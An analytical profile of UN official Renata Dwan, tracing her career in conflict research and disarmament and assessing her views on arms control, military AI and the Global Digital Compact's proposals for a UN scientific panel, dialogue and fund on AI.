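# Renata Dwan on UN digital cooperation and global AI governance

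## Renata Dwan's career and the UN bodies behind her work

Renata Dwan is an Irish scholar of international relations who has spent most of her career at the United Nations or at policy institutes close to it. She directed the UN's disarmament research institute from 2018 to 2020. Later she advised the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology while governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact led to two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts that published its first report in July 2026 and a dialogue among governments that first met in Geneva the same month. Dwan has argued publicly that AI needs global governance and that it could leave poorer countries further behind.

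### From conflict research to digital policy

Dwan's background is in conflict and security, not computing. She took three degrees at Oxford, the last a doctorate on French-American relations, and graduated in 1997. In *Life After DPIR*, a University of Oxford alumni interview from her years in disarmament, she recalls that her first job after graduating was at the EastWest Institute in Budapest. According to the United Nations notice of her later appointment as a director, she was deputy director of the institute's European security programme from 1997 to 1999.

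From there she moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where she ran the programme on armed conflict and conflict management until 2005. Her research on policing in peace operations led to a secondment to the European Union, which began in 2002 and lasted almost two years. She helped plan and set up the EU's first crisis-management operation, in Bosnia. In 2004 she also sat on a task force that Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, had formed to work out a "human security doctrine" for Europe.

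Dwan joined the UN in 2005 and spent the next twelve years working on peacekeeping and crises, at headquarters and in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Mali and Syria. In Syria she was special assistant and chief of staff in the UN's observer mission. Her last job of this period was chief of policy and best practices for the two departments that ran peacekeeping. In that role she promoted discussion of the responsible use of technology in peace operations, according to *Dr. Renata Dwan*, a speaker profile from the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. None of her official biographies mentions any earlier work on technology.

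In 2018, Dwan's career took what she calls "a new direction" when the Secretary-General named her director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. The United Nations library's record dates the appointment to 19 January, and she took over in March. Chatham House, her next employer, later credited her with doubling the size of UNIDIR's research teams and building programmes that linked arms control to conflict management, gender and emerging technologies. This praise appears in a welcome notice, *Renata Dwan Joins as Deputy Director and Senior Executive Officer*, which is not an independent assessment.

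According to the same August 2020 notice, Dwan was due to become deputy director of Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, on 16 November 2020, overseeing its 12 research teams. The UN named the German lawyer Robin Geiss as her successor at UNIDIR on 5 February 2021 (United Nations, *Robin Geiss*, 2021), and he arrived that April (UNIDIR, *Our people*). None of these sources gives Dwan's last day at UNIDIR, but she could hardly have run the Geneva institute from London, so her directorship probably lasted about two years and eight months.

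In Chatham House's *Annual review 2021/22* (2022), published that July, the outgoing director Robin Niblett thanked Dwan for 18 months as deputy director and wrote that she was giving up the role but would remain a senior fellow. She therefore held the post from November 2020 to roughly the middle of 2022.

Little is documented about Dwan's work over the next year and a half. The earliest dated record of her in the Tech Envoy's office is a short briefing on 27 February 2024, *Statement from Renata Dwan, Office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). She said then that the Compact process had been going for more than a year. The office had closed its public consultation on the Compact in April 2023, and the Secretary-General had set out his own proposals for it in May 2023. No dated source places Dwan in the office at either point, so the record does not show that she worked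 on either. The Doha Forum credits her with leading the office's support for the drafting of the Compact, but this describes the process as a whole and does not give her start date.

Dwan was special adviser to the UN Tech Envoy in 2024, but her present post is uncertain. *UN adviser on navigating the risks of AI* (2024), an interview CNN published on 11 December, introduces her in that role. An undated Doha Forum profile also describes the role in the present tense. It most likely dates from around the same time, because it refers to the Compact as already approved and CNN met her at that December's forum. A successor replaced the Tech Envoy's office on 1 January 2025, and no announcement of a later post for Dwan has been found. *Statement from UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) shows that a different official briefed the internet-policy community for the new office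 that February, but it doesn't establish where Dwan had gone. Another undated profile, at NYU's Center on International Cooperation, lists her as a non-resident fellow there and a senior consulting fellow at Chatham House. It omits the UN adviser role, which suggests that it may be the older of the two profiles.

### What the UN bodies can and cannot do

Neither of the UN offices through which Dwan worked on technology can bind a government. Each has a different kind of influence, which outsiders can easily overrate.

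UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, founded in 1980 and dependent on voluntary funding. *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, a profile from Digital Watch, a service that tracks digital diplomacy, describes its daily work. Staff study topics such as cyber-attacks and the use of AI in warfare. In 2019, during Dwan's term as director, the institute launched an online map of the cyber policies of all 193 UN member states, so that governments could see what the others had declared. Its experts also advise the people who chair UN talks on cyber security, for instance on how existing international law applies. UNIDIR is not a party to these talks and has no vote, so when governments disagree on wording, it can only lay out the options. Its reports are the work of their individual writers, so a report on military AI from 2019 or 2020 is not evidence of what Dwan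 thought.

Governments make the decisions on disarmament, and one of the main places they do so is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly. Every member state belongs to it. Each autumn its delegates debate weapons and international security and vote on draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly. These resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly can use them to state a shared view, request a report from the Secretary-General or set up a group to negotiate further, which is how the UN's working groups on cyber security began. It can't use them to outlaw a weapon. That requires a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. A UNIDIR director who addresses the committee is trying to persuade the delegates who vote on the draft resolutions.

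The Tech Envoy's office had a broader subject and perhaps a weaker mandate. The idea came from a June 2019 report by the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* says the panel imagined an envoy who would spot problems early and provide "light-touch coordination" among governments, companies and others. The office opened in 2021, according to its *Response by the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2023). Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had helped lead the panel, became envoy in June 2022. His staff advised the UN's leadership on technology, tried to keep UN agencies from duplicating one another's work, and served as a first point of contact for companies and civil society.

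The office supported the governments' negotiations on the Compact, but two ambassadors led them as co-facilitators, the UN's term for diplomats whom member states trust to guide a text towards agreement. They came first from Rwanda and Sweden, then from Sweden and Zambia. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the co-facilitators set the timetable, summed up the consultations and published the outline that preceded the first draft. An adviser such as Dwan could brief delegations, explain how a proposal might work and perhaps suggest wording. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the final text she contributed.

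On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the envoy's office into the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), still under Gill. The office had previously rested on the Secretary-General's initiative. The change gave it a mandate from member states but no regulatory powers. UN ODET's *Who we are* lists its tasks as advising, coordinating, supporting negotiations among governments and following up on the Compact.

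### Multilateral and multi-stakeholder

Much of the argument over who should govern digital technology is about who takes part in the decisions. In a multilateral process, such as the Compact's, governments negotiate with one another and only they decide. Companies, academics and campaigners gave their views on the Compact separately. The schedule for early 2024 put a consultation with governments on 29 February and one with everybody else on 1 March. In April, delegates began going through the draft in a negotiation among states.

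A multi-stakeholder process puts all these groups in one meeting on a similar footing. The usual example is the Internet Governance Forum, which Dwan briefed in February 2024. The UN convenes it every year, and engineers, firms, activists and officials debate internet policy there, but it takes no binding decisions. People in the field feel strongly about the trade-off involved. Diplomats can commit their states but mostly do not build or run the systems under discussion, while a gathering of the people who do can produce good advice that no government has to follow.

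The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, when the main concern was getting people online who had no internet access. The summit produced a set of "action lines", areas of work that UN agencies still divide among themselves, and a twenty-year review was due in 2025. So when the Compact came along, the UN already had a digital process with its own agencies, meetings and supporters, and it had to explain why it needed another.

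UN ODET argued in a June 2025 statement that WSIS and the Compact complete each other, using languages as an example. WSIS had called for more support for multilingualism online. Developers now train AI language models on online content, so the models reproduce an old bias in that content, and a problem that WSIS identified becomes a problem for the Compact. The example is fair, but ODET was defending its own agreement, and the example does not settle whether two sets of meetings are the best way to deal with one problem.

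Both processes serve the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and education that UN member states set themselves for 2030. These goals are why UN officials so often discuss AI as a question of development. According to Digital Watch's *United Nations High-Level Leaders' Dialogue* (2025), the heads of several UN agencies met in July 2025 to mark the WSIS anniversary and discussed how digital technology could advance the goals and whom it might leave out. Dwan's emphasis on countries that lack data and computing power belongs to this tradition.

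### Reading an official's words

Dwan has published widely on international security, but the sources for her views on AI are mostly speeches, panel discussions and briefings. The only substantial press interview on the subject is with CNN, which edited it for length and clarity. Its factual claims also need checking, since the introduction calls the Compact a "proposed framework" nearly three months after heads of state had approved it.

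What Dwan said on panels is even harder to establish. She discussed the Compact and its links to WSIS in a 45-minute session on 30 May 2024. An AI system produced the written account, Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024), from the recording. Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy, and the summary mistakenly calls the agreement under discussion the "World Digital Pact". The account is good enough to establish which topics came up, but it is poor evidence for a particular phrase or for how strongly Dwan meant something.

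Dwan was also speaking as an official in the Secretary-General's service, who works for all the member states at once. When she explains what the Compact provides, she is relaying what governments were willing to accept, including compromises she may have thought weak or wrong, and she is unlikely to say which ones those were. Her explanation shows that she understood the text and was prepared to defend it in public, but not that she would have written it that way.

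In the CNN interview, Dwan presents UN positions and also gives her own views, sometimes a few lines apart. She calls the plan for a yearly policy dialogue on AI "the UN's proposal" and gives reasons for it. When she is asked about people who are sceptical of AI and its governance, she begins a sentence with "I think" and gives her own assessment of the international initiatives on the most advanced models. Readers can learn more about her from her own views, though she was speaking under her UN title even then.

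How freely she could speak also depended on her job. At Chatham House she was outside the UN. At UNIDIR she led an autonomous research institute, and in the Oxford interview she sounds like a scholar giving her own opinion, not a statement governments had agreed in advance. She said that although technology was changing fast, she had been struck by "the relative continuity of thinking" about security. She had much less room for such remarks in the envoy's office, where a negotiation was under way, and most of what she has said about AI dates from her time there.

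## Arms control and new technologies

Dwan worked on arms control at UNIDIR, and her statements from that time show how she thought about technology before she worked on digital policy. Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons and their use. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a UNIDIR report on military AI, takes its definition from the scholar Jozef Goldblat. The term at first covered rules that slowed an arms race, mainly the nuclear one, without reversing it. It later came to include test bans, export controls and prohibitions on particular weapons or methods of war.

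An arms control agreement may have up to three parts. Limits set what a state may own, test, deploy or do. Verification means checking that it complies, for instance by letting foreign inspectors into a missile base. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make a state's behaviour easier for rivals to predict, such as publishing the rules its forces follow. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that past agreements mostly dealt with specific weapon systems, partly because inspectors can monitor physical objects accurately; they cannot count software in the same way.

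### What Dwan asked of the disarmament bodies

On 17 October 2018, seven months after taking over at UNIDIR, Dwan spoke to the First Committee about partnerships, meaning what companies, scientists and campaigners could contribute to disarmament (United Nations, *First Committee, 10th meeting*, 2018). The Secretary-General's new disarmament agenda covered all these groups in its last chapter, along with women, young people and regional organisations. Dwan noted the irony of lumping them together at the end.

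Dwan argued that diplomats could not assess technology alone. To consider hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and hard to intercept, they would have to talk to defence manufacturers and aeronautical scientists. She quoted Ronit Langer, a student of synthetic biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told a meeting in Geneva that summer that 95 per cent of what it was discussing was "past technology". Dwan used this informal estimate to argue that outsiders should help decide which subjects diplomats discuss.

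She then split the work of a disarmament body into stages: gathering information, framing the problem, making a decision, and then communicating, carrying out, monitoring and evaluating it. Dwan wanted outsiders involved at every stage except the decision, which she expected governments to keep. Her example of framing was UNIDIR's short guides to autonomous weapons, which set out the issues for delegates without recommending an answer. She wanted companies to do more than attend; they could describe likely scenarios and suggest forms of regulation, such as industry standards or transparency arrangements.

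Dwan said the disarmament bodies had talked about partnerships for years but had made "relatively limited progress" in bringing experts, industry and civil society into their meetings. She suggested that annual workshops or quarterly sessions might help. Michael Møller, Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, was blunter at the same meeting, saying that disarmament institutions had fallen into "political inertia" around the turn of the century. Dwan's prepared remarks did not address that deadlock.

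Amandeep Singh Gill, for whom Dwan later worked in the Tech Envoy's office, spoke just before her. He was then running the secretariat of the panel on digital cooperation, and he asked how governments' expert groups on cyber security could work with industry. Dwan suggested more regular contact between the expert groups and industry. She and Gill were discussing multi-stakeholder participation in 2018, six years before governments adopted the Compact.

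### UNIDIR's technology agenda

Dwan returned on 30 October 2018 to present UNIDIR's annual report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd meeting* (2018). The institute had run 38 research projects and published 40 reports, briefing notes and papers. These included guides to AI and to autonomous weapons, which it had issued before governments met to discuss such weapons. She said their purpose was the "informed participation" of all member states. They presumably mattered most to countries with no experts of their own to send.

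Researchers had proposed ways to verify that a site had no nuclear weapons, which Dwan described as turning verification on its head. They had also worked on guidelines for testing anti-satellite weapons. More than 160 people had attended a conference on stability in cyberspace, where the role of private companies was a main theme.

UNIDIR's choice of subjects depended partly on its donors. Voluntary funds made up 91 per cent of its income, five governments gave three-quarters of all contributions, and most of the money came with conditions on when it could be spent and on which projects. By that October, fewer donors had paid than a year earlier. Dwan thanked Sweden for money with looser conditions, and Norway and Switzerland for funding over several years. She promised to keep helping the Conference on Disarmament as far as the institute's finances allowed.

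Dwan can take only part of the credit for UNIDIR's work on AI, because she inherited its programme on autonomous weapons. Kerstin Vignard, a UNIDIR official, had set up the programme in 2013 and led it until 2018. Dwan could announce a new three-year research agenda, which the institute's trustees had approved in June. An independent assessment had found that UNIDIR needed a more visible and forward-looking plan.

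By 2020 the institute was studying not only weapons but also software that advises commanders, the subject of *Modernizing Arms Control*. Dwan was not due to join Chatham House until that November, so she was most likely still director when UNIDIR published the paper. Vignard wrote it with her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli, the philosopher David Danks and the former Canadian disarmament ambassador Paul Meyer, and its conclusions are theirs rather than Dwan's.

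Persi Paoli and colleagues worried that an officer might accept a computer's recommendation without questioning it, a habit known as automation bias. They also questioned arms control's usual assumption that human leaders choose to escalate, since two AI systems might react to each other in ways that neither side intended. They thought a new multilateral treaty on military AI unlikely in the near future and saw more promise in smaller steps. For example, governments could subject decision-support software to the legal reviews that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol already requires for new weapons. They could also try to control AI chips, since controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. The leading AI companies were "noticeably absent" from the talks on autonomous weapons, although Dwan had asked for industry's help in framing such problems two years earlier.

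### The 2019 warning about nuclear war

Dwan's most widely reported statement about security came on 21 May 2019, when she told journalists in Geneva that the risk of nuclear weapons being used was higher than at any time since the Second World War. Reuters' *Risk of nuclear war now highest since WW2* gives her reasons:

1. Every state with nuclear weapons was modernising its arsenal.
2. The arms-control landscape was changing, partly because of strategic competition between the United States and China.
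3. New kinds of war, in which armed groups and private forces played a larger part, were eroding traditional arms control.
4. New technologies were doing the same by blurring the line between offence and defence.

Dwan connected this to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries had backed and the nuclear powers opposed. Disarmament talks had made no progress for two decades, and she thought the treaty came partly from frustration and partly from recognition of the danger. She also thought the UN Security Council was not giving the question enough attention.

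Sam Dudin, a nuclear-policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, answered her in the institute's *Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use Still Lower Than During Cold War*. He agreed that the risk had grown in recent years but named five occasions when it had been higher: the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and a NATO exercise in 1983. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that a pilot could physically have fired on his own. Days of American pressure led a Soviet submarine commander to order a nuclear torpedo made ready, but his second-in-command talked him out of using it. In 1969, Mao Zedong and other Chinese leaders fled Beijing because they feared a Soviet nuclear attack.

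Dudin is right about the comparison. Dwan's four reasons describe growing pressures, but they don't establish that the danger had passed its level in October 1962. She also needed to show that these pressures together outweighed a direct confrontation between two superpowers, and Reuters reports no argument for that. Dudin's evidence is also imperfect, because near-misses can stay secret for a long time. He notes that nobody had reported fleeing leaders or readied torpedoes in recent years, but the Americans of 1962 did not know that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Still, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the danger is at a record level, and 2019 had no open crisis on the scale of Cuba.

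Dwan's premises are better supported than her conclusion. Dudin lists them and disputes none, and Møller had told the First Committee the previous October that the nuclear powers were still modernising their arsenals. Events since 2019 also support what Dwan said about arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles collapsed in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

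The premise about armed groups supports the claim about nuclear use least well. Militias and private armies may complicate agreements between states, but they do not own nuclear weapons, and Reuters reports no argument connecting them to nuclear use. The premise about technology is more plausible, because a government that cannot tell whether a rival's new system is defensive may prepare for an attack. However, Reuters does not report Dwan naming any technology, so her remark can't be treated as a warning about AI.

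Dwan's reasons would have supported a narrower claim, such as the one Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made in October 2018 that international security was in its worst state since the end of the Cold War. That comparison excludes the Cuban and Berlin crises, so Dudin's examples would not have contradicted it.

### Promoting technology and restricting it

At Chatham House, Dwan widened her focus from weapons to technologies that governments want their own industries to develop. In mid-2021 she chaired a webinar there with the British business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, and three specialists. She asked how countries could invest in emerging technologies, protect them from rivals and regulate them at the same time. These aims conflict. For example, a government that blocks a foreign purchase of a chip company protects the company's secrets but may drive away the money and talent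 it needs.

Dwan's questions as chair are weak evidence of her opinions, but she also argued that a national-security framework is a poor fit for "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Missiles belong largely to defence, she said, while the newer technologies serve ordinary consumers and businesses as much as armies. Patricia Lewis, who ran Chatham House's security programme, objected that space rockets and nuclear missiles use the same technology. She said governments had managed to separate the two, but it took a long time and produced clubs of countries that had the technology and kept others out. Lewis's example weakens Dwan's contrast but does not remove it, because far more people use AI than rocket technology.

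Dwan also drew a lesson from nuclear security, where governments worked together after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep nuclear material and money away from terrorists. She observed that such cooperation becomes much harder when the threat is another state. Even close allies, she later added, hesitate to share information once national security is involved. She summed up the panel's shared advice as not to "over-securitise" regulation, meaning not to treat every technology as a security matter. She drew this mainly from Lewis and from Zoe Weinberg, an American technology-policy specialist.

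### Whether arms control can work for AI

Wan and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, think arms control has something to offer. They examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues infer that states accept inspectors when they have much to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

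Wan and colleagues therefore look to a method that does not depend on inspectors. In 2007 a group of states grew tired of vetoes in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum that also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. These states began separate negotiations in Oslo on cluster munitions, with a shared goal, a two-year deadline, voting, and seats for civil society. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories. Wan and colleagues want the same for autonomous weapons. They concede that the United States, Russia and China never signed and that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. They maintain that the treaty has made using these weapons more damaging to a country's reputation, but offer no evidence.

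Wan and colleagues open with an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 that, according to Iranian authorities, killed 168 people. They cite an investigation that found the likely cause was out-of-date data in an AI targeting system, whose output people then trusted. The proposed remedy, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, would not clearly cover such a system, which is closer to the decision-support software that UNIDIR's researchers had singled out in 2020.

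Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability that counting weapons cannot contain. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it, and they cite German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. They argue that Washington should instead deny its rivals advanced chips and the tools to make them. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, which includes the argument about verification.

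That argument is strong against any treaty that tries to cap what AI models can do. It is weaker against rules on conduct, such as a requirement that a person approve each strike, though those too would be hard to verify. Dodge and Hochberg also rely on hardware selectively. If chips are scarce and visible enough for export controls, governments could in principle count them under an agreement. They would reply that export controls do not need China's consent, but their own examples of smuggling and of Chinese access through cloud services show how far China can get around those controls.

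*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that governments at the talks on autonomous weapons agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument. Others held that existing law was enough, and delegates still disagreed over whether the talks should cover only "lethal" systems. In November 2026, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future rules would bind states.

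Some of Dwan's lessons explain this outcome better than others. Her 2018 plan would have improved the information and the framing, but after more than a decade of discussion the obstacle was the decision, the only stage she left to governments alone. In the same speech she cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a case where campaigners helped advance disarmament, though she did not propose negotiating on AI in the same way. Her 2021 remark about rivalry between states explains the deadlock better, because governments that could cooperate against terrorists are now being asked to restrain themselves.

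## The Global Digital Compact and its proposals on AI

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021, when regulating AI was one item on a list that also included internet access, personal data and human rights online. When governments adopted the Compact three years later, they committed to creating two new UN bodies on AI. Dwan worked in the Tech Envoy's office, which was the secretariat for the negotiation, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Second IGF 2024 Open Consultations* (2024). Her job included explaining the drafts to people who doubted that the UN needed another digital process.

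### How governments negotiated the Compact

Dwan (2024), in *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations*, gave the Internet Governance Forum a short history of the process in February 2024. The co-facilitators had spent 2023 on "deep dives", single-theme sessions open to governments and everyone else. Digital Watch lists eight between March and June, on subjects ranging from data protection to AI. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a slide presentation to a UN committee on science and technology, reports that over 5,000 people took part across 15 meetings.

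The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who led the process from October 2023, then circulated a two-page outline and asked whether it had the right structure. Governments and outside groups could respond at meetings or in writing until early March. Dwan credited the two ambassadors with making room for non-governmental voices throughout the process. She told the forum to expect a "zero draft", the UN's name for a first full version, by the end of March, and it came out on 1 April.

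Dwan also said that the arrival of ChatGPT had "turbocharged" digital cooperation. The UN already wanted a Compact when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first co-facilitators took up their role, but the release may well explain why AI became so prominent in it. In the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), issued the following May, Guterres called AI governance one of three urgent areas.

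William Drake, who teaches at Columbia Business School, gave a less flattering history at the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's April 2024 seminar, *The UN's Global Digital Compact*. He said Guterres had also proposed a new yearly forum on digital cooperation. Companies and campaigners objected that it would duplicate the Internet Governance Forum, the idea faded, and the Tech Envoy moved quickly on to AI. The two accounts are compatible, since ChatGPT made governments want to discuss AI, and the Tech Envoy's office had a reason to take up the subject after the forum proposal failed.

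The Summit of the Future adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. The final negotiations were difficult, even though the Compact would not bind any government. UN negotiators often finish a text by "silence procedure", in which a final version stands unless a government objects before a deadline. More than ten governments objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. At the summit, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Compact is an annex, but the Assembly declined to consider the amendment.

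### The three AI proposals, as drafted and as adopted

Dwan named three AI proposals in the draft compact at a WSIS forum in Geneva on 30 May 2024. Her fellow panellist Sorina Teleanu, an analyst at the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, had begun to list what was new in the draft but hesitated over the AI section, and Dwan took over. The table compares Dwan's account with the version then under negotiation, which the co-facilitators had issued on 15 May, and with the final text.

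| Proposal | Draft of 15 May 2024 | Dwan's description, 30 May | Adopted Compact, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses the risks and opportunities of AI and other emerging technologies | Less about risk than about giving all countries access to knowledge of trends | Assesses the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI alone |
| Dialogue | A "contact group" of government experts on AI safety and governance, meeting yearly | A yearly global exchange on approaches to governing AI | A dialogue among governments and all relevant stakeholders, with no set frequency |
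| Fund | A global fund, starting with $100 million in voluntary contributions | A fund for data sets, skills and computing power | A request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary ways to finance AI capacity |

Dwan's description of the panel was meant to correct Teleanu, who had just said that the panel would seek consensus about risks. Teleanu's account was closer to the draft. In the text that Digital Watch published, governments would commit to a panel that assessed risks scientifically and contributed to "mitigation measures", and the adopted Compact still includes risk assessment in the panel's job. Dwan may have been thinking of governments with no AI experts of their own, for whom UNIDIR also wrote guides when she ran the institute. A reliable account of what is coming would be useful to them even if it didn't assess the dangers. But a delegate who relied on her description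 would have underestimated what the panel could be asked to judge.

Dwan's description of the dialogue was out of date when she gave it, but it turned out to be closer to the final text. The zero draft had included an annual global dialogue. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* records that the co-facilitators replaced it two weeks before the session with the contact group, a narrower gathering of officials responsible for AI. Dwan still spoke of a dialogue. She wanted governments writing their own AI strategies to compare experience on safety, bias and rights, and on making different countries' rules work together. She praised the groups of states already doing this outside the UN.

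By September the dialogue was back in the compact, with companies and civil society included, but it was no longer described as annual. Governments agreed only that it would take place alongside existing UN meetings. Dwan still called it annual when she spoke to CNN that December.

The negotiation weakened the fund more than the other proposals. Dwan had presented it as a way to do what no country could do alone, such as gathering large data sets or paying for computing power. The draft proposed a modest initial $100 million, or about $750,000 each if shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Governments did not agree to create the fund and only asked Guterres for ideas on voluntary financing.

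The General Assembly can set up a panel or a forum by passing a resolution, as it did in August 2025 with its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It has no comparable way to make donors pay into a voluntary fund. Of Dwan's three proposals, governments most weakened the one that depended on new money.

### Implementation and money

Dwan had anticipated the funding problem. Henri Monceau, the ambassador who moderated the Geneva session, asked her what she would find missing from the draft if she represented a state. (The machine transcript prints part of his question under her name.) She said the draft lacked detail on how governments would carry it out, which she thought normal in a strategic document for heads of state. She also said it had too little on finance, and she wondered whether the following year might bring pledges from governments or companies.

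The draft included the AI fund and encouraged governments to put more development aid into digital projects, but outside the AI fund it had no sums or named donors. In the next draft, of 26 June, the co-facilitators added a sentence saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". Governments removed that sentence from the opening paragraphs before adopting the Compact.

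On implementation Dwan had a definite view, which was that governments should set targets together at the UN and carry them out elsewhere. She complained, politely, that everyone she had met in Geneva that week wanted to discuss bodies and mechanisms before they had settled how ambitious to be. The draft contained numbers, which she said came from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. By 2030 governments would aim to:

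- bring the cost of basic broadband below 2 per cent of average income among the poorest 40 per cent of each country's population;
- offer everyone a connection of at least 10 megabits per second;
- give at least 80 per cent of people basic digital skills.

National programmes, the UN's regional economic commissions and bodies such as the African Union would do the work, often in partnership with companies. Governments would report on it in the reviews they already write for the Sustainable Development Goals. Dwan gave the example of small island states, where networks have to work across borders for people to be connected at all. Diplomats in New York are poorly placed to arrange that. She also wanted developing countries to produce digital goods and services as well as buy them.

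This plan has the advantage of using existing institutions, but no one in particular is responsible if a country does nothing. Teleanu raised a related worry she had heard from African delegates, that the UN was discussing AI with countries where people still lacked electricity. A global target for digital skills does not help a government in that position decide what to pay for first.

Later events suggest that Dwan was right about the gap. More than four months after the Compact's adoption, an official from the successor to her office said in the Internet Governance Forum's *First IGF 2025 Open Consultations* (2025) that UN agencies had formed a working group and were designing an online map of who was doing what. The agencies were still discussing "blueprints" for national and regional implementation, because a government might know about the Compact but not know where to begin.

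### Objections in Geneva

Several people in the Geneva audience thought the UN already had too many digital bodies. An Indian delegate said his country was "very confused" about where to send people and wanted a single UN body for all technology. He also asked where the panel and the fund would sit.

Dwan replied that health, agriculture and the environment each have a digital side, so one organisation could not handle it all. She suggested that the Tech Envoy's office could coordinate the others. She agreed that the number of events was a concern but doubted that anyone could reduce it.

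Dwan was right about the single body, since specialists in crop data and in online child safety have little to gain from sharing an institution. But the delegate was also complaining about attendance, and the Compact would add at least a dialogue and a review to his calendar. Dwan did not tell him where the panel and the fund would be based, and the coordinating role she recommended would go to her own office. Drake told the April seminar that sceptics saw "bureaucracy building" in such plans. The UN was so short of cash that spring, he noted, that it was switching off lights and lifts in Geneva.

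A Belgian diplomat raised the rivalry between Geneva and New York. Most of the UN's digital expertise is in Geneva, where companies and campaigners can take part more easily, but governments were negotiating the Compact in New York. Dwan, who had worked in both cities, agreed that Geneva was more open but thought New York had other strengths. She argued that the General Assembly puts pressure on all governments to reach one agreement, while Geneva's specialised agencies can diverge, and that New York is where governments discuss the development goals.

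She added that diplomats already manage this split in humanitarian work and in arms control, for which she used to travel to New York every year. In March, Grynspan (2024) had said in *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's informal discussion* that people in both cities valued the link between them.

That answer works better for large countries than for small ones. Monceau said that when he visited New York at the start of the process, many delegations told him they had no digital experts and very few staff. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups, had made the same point at the April seminar, arguing that developing countries would fragment their efforts if they had to follow one process in each city. She proposed basing the Compact's follow-up in Geneva with a liaison in New York, whereas the zero draft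 proposed the reverse. Dwan's arms-control comparison does not help much here, because some countries could not afford experts in that field either.

The Compact's overlap with WSIS was partly a matter of timing. Governments were due to review WSIS in 2025, the Compact soon afterwards and the Sustainable Development Goals by 2030. Teleanu thought critics exaggerated the duplication, because the Compact contained few new processes. But she wanted the three reviews coordinated so that small missions could cope.

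Dwan hoped that the WSIS review would build the Compact's five objectives into the existing action lines. She also suggested moving some of the Compact's targets into whatever goals follow in 2030. For example, a target for digital skills could become part of an education goal. When a participant asked whether 2030 might be a better time for a full review, she acknowledged that the timing might need rethinking.

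This was close to what the WSIS community wanted. IISD's *WSIS+20 Forum Event Takes Stock of Key Trends in Leveraging ICT* reports that the forum's chair found broad agreement that the Compact should use and strengthen the existing meetings. Dwan did not address why the targets needed a separate agreement if they would end up being pursued through WSIS and the development goals.

Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan, a former EU diplomat, objected that governments were still negotiating a text line by line when they could involve many more citizens and produce an agreement that changed with the technology. Dwan agreed. She said diplomats were using 19th-century tools on 21st-century problems, and that arguments over wording often hid the purpose of a text. Nobody in such a negotiation asks why a third of the world is still offline or what incentives have kept it that way.

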